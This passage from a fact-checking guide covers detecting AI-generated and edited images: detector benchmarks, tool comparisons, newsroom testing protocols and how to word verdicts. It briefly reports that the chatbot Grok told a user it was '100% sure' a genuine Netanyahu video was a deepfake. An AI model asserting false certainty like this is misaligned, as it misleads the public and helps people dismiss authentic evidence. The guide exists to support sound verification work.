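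People then checked which areas had been chosen and removed edits that had failed, looked obviously fake or barely changed the meaning. The researchers added 18,733 forgeries of noticeable objects, either taken from older collections or made automatically, bringing the total to 23,632.

The localiser TRACE builds on the outlining program SAM 3 and adds filters that bring out fine detail. On edits made with the four steps, it scored an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.85, compared with 0.74 for the next best network after retraining on the same data. On the full test set, the scores were 0.79 and 0.70.

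These results show that TRACE is good at outlining edits to important parts of a picture, but not that it can recognise a change of meaning. The collection has no harmless edits that the network should leave unmarked, so the test can't measure whether the network distinguishes a new insult on a placard from a corrected colour. The edits are also concentrated on noticeable objects, which could encourage the object bias described earlier. The second-best network on the full set was another general-purpose outlining program.

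TRACE might mark the changed word on Whittome's placard, but it would not recover the word "refugees". A checker would still need an earlier copy or a witness to establish the original wording. A mark on a news photograph also would not show whether the accompanying text repeated the false detail or corrected it.

### When proof of fabrication settles the claim

Sometimes the claim is that a picture is a real photograph, so proving that it isn't one refutes the claim. In September 2026, a post compared the appearance of Melania Trump and Caitlyn Jenner using two supposedly real photographs. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) found an OpenAI watermark in the picture of Jenner, while the picture of Trump was a genuine photograph from January 2025. The comparison depended on both pictures being real, so the watermark refuted it.

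The same applies when someone submits a picture as a record of a particular condition. The shopfront photograph described earlier, with two parked vehicles edited out, was supposed to prove that someone had cleared a fire hazard. If a checker can show the edit, the picture no longer proves that, however realistic the empty space looks.

Proving that a picture is fake is also powerful when the picture is the only evidence for an event. In February 2025, an AI-generated image supposedly showed a "migrant mob" with axes in a Birmingham hospital. It got more than 1.7 million views after Elon Musk shared it, according to Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues. Showing that the image was generated removed the apparent evidence for an attack, but it took information about the hospital to establish that none had happened, because people can also make fake pictures of real events.

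A fake image showed the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, being led from a plane in different clothes from those in verified pictures. Proving that the image was fabricated refutes the claim that it is a photograph of his arrival, but not the claim that US forces had captured him, which was true.

Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues classified the Maduro image as only "narrowly inaccurate", meaning the broad understanding it created was essentially correct. They put 18 of their 112 cases in this group and judged the other 94 substantively false or misleading. Such judgements are partly subjective, and an outside study of their method warned that different users could reach inconsistent results. Fact-checkers had selected the cases, so 94 out of 112 can't be used to estimate how likely an AI-generated picture is to mislead.

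For a claim about an event, fact-checkers usually combine evidence of fabrication with evidence from outside the picture. In 60 of the 112 cases, they relied partly on the absence of credible reports. One image supposedly showed the wreckage of a satellite that an Iranian missile had brought down. Full Fact pointed out that nobody had reported such an attack, and that it would probably have created space debris that companies and governments could detect. Such outside evidence remains useful even if no detector can distinguish a forged picture from a photograph.

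## Choosing a tool, using its result and writing the verdict

Fact-checkers usually access the detectors described so far through browser plugins and websites, which differ in how much they show and how much interpretation they leave to the user.

### What the tools show

Some tools show the output of forensic filters but give no verdict. Commercial classifiers give a verdict and a percentage but little else, and a few platforms combine several detectors. The table draws on *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* (Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026) and *Media Intelligence Platform*, an October 2026 description of a system from the Austrian Institute of Technology.

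| Tool | What the user sees | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| InVID-WeVerify, a browser plugin | Separate maps from error level analysis (ELA) and from JPEG, noise and copy-move tests; links to reverse image search; a magnifier | No overall verdict and no sensitivity settings |
| Forensically, a website | ELA, copy-move matches, noise, metadata and content credentials | Sliders change the result; pictures stay on the user's computer |
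| FotoForensics, a website | Mainly ELA and metadata | No settings; no guarantee of privacy for public uploads |
| FaceOnLive and DecopyAI, commercial classifiers | "Real" or "fake", with a percentage for manipulation | Undisclosed models and training data |
| Bitmind, a commercial classifier | "Real" or "fake", with its confidence in that verdict | A high percentage can mean that the picture looks real |
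| Media Intelligence Platform | A forgery score and mask from one module; a generated-image score and heat map from another | The mask and the heat map mean different things |

In the Media Intelligence Platform, the mask marks pixels that the localiser classifies as altered. The heat map marks the areas that most influenced the verdict on whether the whole image is generated, so if it highlights a face, the street behind it may be generated too. Users can choose among four detectors for generated images and 16 methods of drawing the heat map, so they can easily keep trying until one result confirms a suspicion. A checker should choose the detector and the method before uploading the picture.

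InVID-WeVerify's documentation warns that a single filter may mark genuine pictures, and advises users to look for agreement between filters. But several filters can also mark the same area of a genuine picture. When Rettinger and colleagues ran the plugin on an untouched photograph with a brightly coloured object against a contrasting background, ELA and several compression filters all marked the same area because they reacted to the same contrast.

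### Two investigators and six public tools

Rettinger and colleagues tested the six public tools in the table with the help of two investigators who had analysed images for law enforcement. To test the three forensic tools, an investigator ran all the available filters on 100 pictures, 63 of them fake, and decided whether each was real. They tested the three classifiers, which output a verdict directly, on a different set of 150 pictures, 90 of them fake. One investigator had already judged those 150 by eye, using only zoom.

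The last column gives the likelihood ratio of a "fake" verdict, calculated from the two error rates.

| Tool or person | Fakes caught | Genuine pictures wrongly flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensically | 83% | 30% | 2.8 |
| FotoForensics | 84% | 43% | 1.9 |
| InVID-WeVerify | 87% | 62% | 1.4 |
| FaceOnLive | 70% | 8% | 8.4 |
| Bitmind | 52% | 8% | 6.3 |
| DecopyAI | 48% | 7% | 7.2 |
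| Investigator, by eye | 94% | 7% | 14 |

The forensic tools led the investigators to flag many genuine pictures, while the classifiers missed many fakes. Some of the false alarms may have been correct detections of editing, because the "real" pictures included edited photographs. The forensic tools' results also depend on the person reading the filters. The two groups of tools were tested on different pictures, so their scores are only roughly comparable.

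Using the forensic tools, the investigators named the correct technique for only 17% to 22% of the fakes, so a mark in a filter's output is poor grounds for writing that a picture was edited "with AI". All three classifiers missed all ten images from HeyGen, a commercial avatar generator, and their confidence was sometimes high when they were wrong.

FaceOnLive and the investigator disagreed about roughly 35 of the 150 pictures, and the investigator was right about 29 of those. When they agreed, they were right 97% of the time. An experienced person's judgement can therefore be a useful separate check, but one investigator can't represent people in general. Participants in Li and colleagues' test, for example, missed most generated images of war and disasters that had been shared online.

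The investigator finished judging the pictures before the classifiers analysed them, so this experiment can't show whether seeing a score or heat map improves someone's judgement or leads them to trust a wrong result.

### What fact-checkers need from a tool

WITNESS, a human rights organisation that specialises in video and its verification, runs the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which connects fact-checkers with forensic experts. *TRIED*, by anlen and Wojciak, draws on the force's cases from March 2023 to April 2025 and on interviews with fact-checkers and the experts. Fact-checkers often said they found confidence scores hard to interpret. Some also admitted that they overlooked whether a tool was still maintained and abandoned unhelpful tools without checking later whether updates had improved them.

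In one case from Mexico, journalists ran an original photograph and a manipulated version through several public detectors. The results conflicted, and one detector flagged the original. Such cases and interviews identify problems without measuring how common they are. WITNESS used them to develop the TRIED benchmark, a checklist with six criteria:

1. **Real-world conditions.** The tool should cope with compressed and reposted files, or warn users when it can't.
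2. **Transparency.** Users should know what kinds of manipulation the tool covers, broadly what data it learned from and which areas look suspicious.
3. **Access.** Cost, language, technical skill, internet speed and privacy should not exclude the intended users.
4. **Fairness.** Developers should test the tool across regions and groups of people. Experts told WITNESS that popular face datasets consist largely of white faces, which made detectors more likely to label other faces fake.
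5. **Durability.** Developers should update the tool, tell users about the changes and withdraw it when maintenance ends.
6. **Fit with other checks.** The tool should support methods such as geolocation and witness interviews, and not present its result as final.

Because forgers can use details of a detector's training data to evade it, anlen and Wojciak recommend publishing a general description instead of the exact data or code. A newsroom can't work out error rates from a general description, so it has to measure them itself.

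### Testing a tool before adopting it

NewsGuard's comparison of genuine, lightly edited and heavily edited pictures is a good model for a local test. A newsroom could adapt it as follows:

1. Choose 40 photographs for which the newsroom has the camera files. Include local faces, clothing, signs and weather, as well as night scenes and crowds.
2. Make a light edit of each, such as a modest correction to the brightness, and confirm that it hides nothing relevant.
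3. Make a second edit that changes the meaning. In a 2024 test, WITNESS replaced a car with a tank in a real photograph of Ukrainian refugees, and a detector rated the result unlikely to be AI-generated, according to the Reuters Institute's *Spotting the deepfakes in this year of elections*.
4. Save all three versions as they would normally arrive: as a direct file, after a trip through the local messaging app, and as a screenshot. This gives 360 files.
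5. Hide the answers from the person running the tool, and fix the threshold in advance.
6. Count the three kinds of picture separately for each route.

The numbers in this table are invented to show how to read the results.

| Version | Flagged as direct files | Flagged after the messaging app | Flagged as screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 1 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Lightly edited | 22 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
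| Meaning changed | 30 of 40 | 21 of 40 | 14 of 40 |

This newsroom could use the tool to look for signs of editing in direct files, but it should not use it on screenshots, where the tool misses most of the serious edits and flags 15% of genuine pictures. On any route, a flag is weak evidence that an edit changed the picture's meaning, because the tool also flags many light edits. A single accuracy figure would not show these problems. The three copies of each photograph are not independent tests, so the sample size for each error rate is still 40.

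The newsroom should also test how its staff respond to the tool. Colleagues who haven't seen the pictures can judge each one, look at the tool's output and then judge it again. Suppose they correct a mistaken judgement on 30% of the pictures the tool gets right, and abandon a correct one on 50% of the pictures it gets wrong. If the tool is right on 90 of 100 pictures, they correct 27 judgements and spoil 5. If it is right on only 60, they correct 18 and spoil 20. Running the exercise once with the score alone and once with the heat map, on different pictures, would show which display helps more.

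The test needs repeating when the developer updates the tool or when a new image generator becomes popular. Separate batches of entirely generated images are worth adding to it if the tool is meant to detect them.

### Real pictures dismissed with scores and heat maps

Bare scores can do harm when people use them to dismiss genuine material, as happened with the café video of Benjamin Netanyahu described earlier. On 15 March 2026, a post on X claimed that a detection app had shown the video to be "96.9% created with AI", according to IBTimes UK's *'They Say I'm What?'*. The post presented a suspicion score as a measure of how much of the video was artificial. Another post that day gave a new Netanyahu video a 78.9% chance of being AI-generated, as IBTimes UK's *Where Is Netanyahu?* reports. The chatbot Grok told a user that it was "100% sure" the café video was a deepfake, according to NDTV.

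Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, instead checked the scene, matching beams and shelves in the video to footage of the same café from September 2025. The café had also posted pictures of the visit. Specialists' detectors were less consistent. The company GetReal Security found no signs of AI, while two researchers at Northwestern University had mixed results.

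In *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*, Chowdhury (2026) reports that three expert teams working with WITNESS found no significant evidence of AI manipulation in the video. They thought a phone's portrait mode had probably blurred the background. By then, many viewers had decided the video was fake.

Heat maps can look even more convincing than scores. On 1 March 2026, the photojournalist Erfan Kouchari photographed survivors of a strike in eastern Tehran. A user on X then posted coloured "heatmaps" of the pictures, along with answers from Gemini and ChatGPT, and called the pictures very likely AI-generated. Two specialists examined the heat maps for *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026). Both found the maps abnormal, and one believed that AI had generated them.

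One objection to the heat maps was that detectors for generated images normally judge the whole picture, not separate patches. This alone doesn't prove the maps were fabricated, because some platforms, such as the one from Austria, do draw heat maps for generated images. A second photographer had recorded the same scene seconds later from another position, which was stronger evidence that the photographs were authentic. Kouchari also posted the unedited and edited versions side by side. The edited versions were heavily processed but showed the same people in the same positions.

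A different error affected the analysis of a *New York Times* photograph of crowds in Tehran on 9 March. An account called the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute posted an ELA picture as evidence that the photograph was fabricated, in a thread that got more than 600,000 views. The account had analysed a screenshot of an Instagram post, including the app's buttons, so the result mostly showed the effects of the screenshot and its compression. In TheWrap's *New York Times Defends Tehran Square Image After Allegations of AI Manipulation*, a spokesperson for the newspaper made a similar point and called the photograph genuine.

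People can dismiss a photograph without any technical evidence. After the bombing of a school in Minab, Iran's foreign minister posted a picture of graves being dug for the victims. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) reports that some accounts in the Iranian diaspora called it AI-generated, although later checks confirmed it was authentic. In India, a lawyer with a large following claimed that the photo showed Indonesia during the Covid pandemic. That post had more than 600,000 views when the fact-checking site Alt News investigated.

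Neither account mentions a detector score, and a detector could not have disproved the Indonesia claim. Alt News found the picture on Reuters' website, dated 2 March 2026, and matched other photographs of the burial site to satellite images of Minab's cemetery. This established the location, but not the number of victims or who had bombed the school.

### Using scores to sort large volumes

Quick scores can still be useful despite these problems. A newsroom that receives hundreds of pictures a day can't investigate each one, and a score can help it decide where to start. Rettinger and colleagues recommend automated screening followed by closer examination of the flagged pictures.

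If 50 of 1,000 incoming pictures are fake, a classifier with FaceOnLive's error rates would flag 35 of the fakes and about 79 genuine pictures. A random selection of 114 pictures would include only about six fakes. The classifier would therefore save staff a lot of work, even though more than two-thirds of its flags would be wrong.

Screening becomes risky when staff treat every unflagged picture as genuine. Those 886 pictures would include 15 fakes and probably most of the out-of-context photographs. The newsroom should therefore also examine unflagged pictures that are spreading quickly or could cause serious harm. It should keep the scores out of published verdicts, because an accusation needs much stronger evidence than a score.

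### From claim to verdict: an invented case

This case is a composite. The town, people and results are invented.

At 11 a.m. on 12 November, a post shows a police officer pointing a rifle at a crowd outside the town hall in Norhaven. The caption reads, "Police opened fire on flood protesters this morning." A reader sends the picture to a newsroom through a messaging app.

1. **Separate the claims.** The checker saves the post and writes down what it asserts: that the picture is from Norhaven, that it is from this morning, that the officer had a rifle, and that police fired.
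2. **Look for an earlier copy.** A reverse search with the full picture finds nothing. A crop of the town hall leads to a gallery from June 2024, in which the same officer is holding a loudhailer.
3. **Compare the copies.** The folds in the officer's sleeve and the position of a passer-by's foot match, so both pictures come from the same exposure. After alignment, most pixels differ by fewer than 5 brightness levels, but those around the officer's hands differ by about 60.
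4. **Contact the source.** The photographer sends the camera file. It shows the loudhailer and has a capture date of 3 June 2024, the day of a festival that other photographers also covered.
5. **Run the tools.** The newsroom's forgery tool flags the viral copy and marks the hands. A synthetic image detector returns a low score, and the watermark checkers find nothing.
6. **Check the event.** There was a flood protest this morning. Two reporters who were present heard no shots, the hospital has no gunshot patients, and police deny firing.

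The checker can now write that someone altered an old photograph. The evidence does not show who did it or whether they used AI. The claim about gunfire needs a separate sentence, based on evidence from the reporters and the hospital.

If steps 2 to 4 had failed, the verdict on the picture would have been "inconclusive". In the newsroom's invented test, the tool flagged 21 of 40 seriously edited pictures that came through the messaging app and 2 of 40 genuine ones, so its flag has a likelihood ratio of 10.5. If one in ten pictures sent in by readers has had a serious edit and the rest are untouched, a flag raises the chance of a serious edit from 10% to about 54%. The mark on the officer's hands would therefore be a good reason to keep searching, but not enough to settle the verdict.

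### Wording the verdict

A verdict should describe the picture and the claim separately, and state only what the evidence supports. The table gives wording that a newsroom could adapt.

| Verdict | Evidence it needs | Model wording |
|---|---|---|
| Altered | An original or earlier copy from the same exposure, with a visible difference | "Someone altered this photograph. The original, from June 2024, shows the officer holding a loudhailer, not a rifle. We don't know who changed it or which program they used. We found no evidence that police fired at today's protest." |
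| Generated | The creator's account and files, or a watermark together with details that rule out a real photograph of the scene | "This is not a photograph of the funeral. It has a watermark from an AI company's tools, and the building does not match any at the cemetery. Officials have reported deaths, but this picture is not evidence of them." |
| Genuine but misused | A dated earlier publication or the photographer's file, and a confirmed place or event | "This is a real photograph, but it shows a flood in Spain in 2019. A news agency published it that year. It does not show this week's flood." |
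| Inconclusive | A record of the checks and of why they did not settle the question | "We could not establish whether this picture is genuine. We found only a small screenshot, which our tools cannot judge reliably. The original file or another view of the scene could settle the question." |

A low forgery score alone does not justify the verdict "genuine but misused", because many detectors miss unfamiliar edits. Harmless AI processing can cause a high score, so the score is not enough to support a verdict of "generated". If the only evidence of alteration is a region marked by a localiser and a shadow that points the wrong way, "probably altered" is more accurate than "altered".

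Published fact-checks show how word choice can add or remove a claim. In October 2026, a picture supposedly showed the Saudi defence minister kissing the hand of Iran's president. Geo News called it altered and pointed to the original from July, in which a different Saudi official was shaking the president's hand. Dunya News' *Viral image of Saudi defence minister kissing Iranian president's hand is AI-manipulated* (2026) also claimed that AI was used, which requires separate evidence because the original photo proves only that the picture was altered.

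CBC's fact-check of a photograph of Iran's supreme leader in July called it "AI-edited" in the headline but ["edited or generated" in the text](CBC).

 The broader wording is safer when the evidence shows only that someone used an AI tool.

Platforms' labels can make this distinction even less clear. Full Fact's *Fake picture of human chain around Iranian power plant circulates online* calls the image fake but rates it "altered" for Facebook's fact-checking scheme. A newsroom that must use such a label can still explain in the text whether a real photograph exists.

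Full Fact was more precise about a picture of an Iranian footballer holding up a pink school bag in memory of the children killed in Minab. *Viral image of Iran footballer holding pink school bag is AI* cites an OpenAI watermark and explains that the kit and scene don't match photographs of the team's matches that year. It also points out that players really had held up school bags in March, so readers learn that the picture is fake without concluding that the tribute never happened. When the event itself is uncertain, the verdict should mention that, as Lead Stories did in October with the headline phrase "AI Image Illustrates Unconfirmed Incident".

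Detectors' percentages need more explanation than they usually get. In a fact-check of an AI-generated picture of the Minab funeral, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that one detector gave a 97% probability of AI and another rated the picture 3% real. Both figures mean that the tool strongly favoured "fake", and neither comes with an error rate. Dawn also described two identical photo frames beside the bodies, which readers could check for themselves.

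The Reuters Institute article advises fact-checkers to publish which tools they used, the tools' known limits and how they interpreted the confidence levels. Rettinger and colleagues add that each result should be treated as specific to the date of the test, because tools change. A newsroom could write: "On 12 November, our forgery tool flagged this copy. In our tests, it also flagged 2 of 40 genuine photographs sent through the same app. We based our verdict on the original photograph, not on this result."
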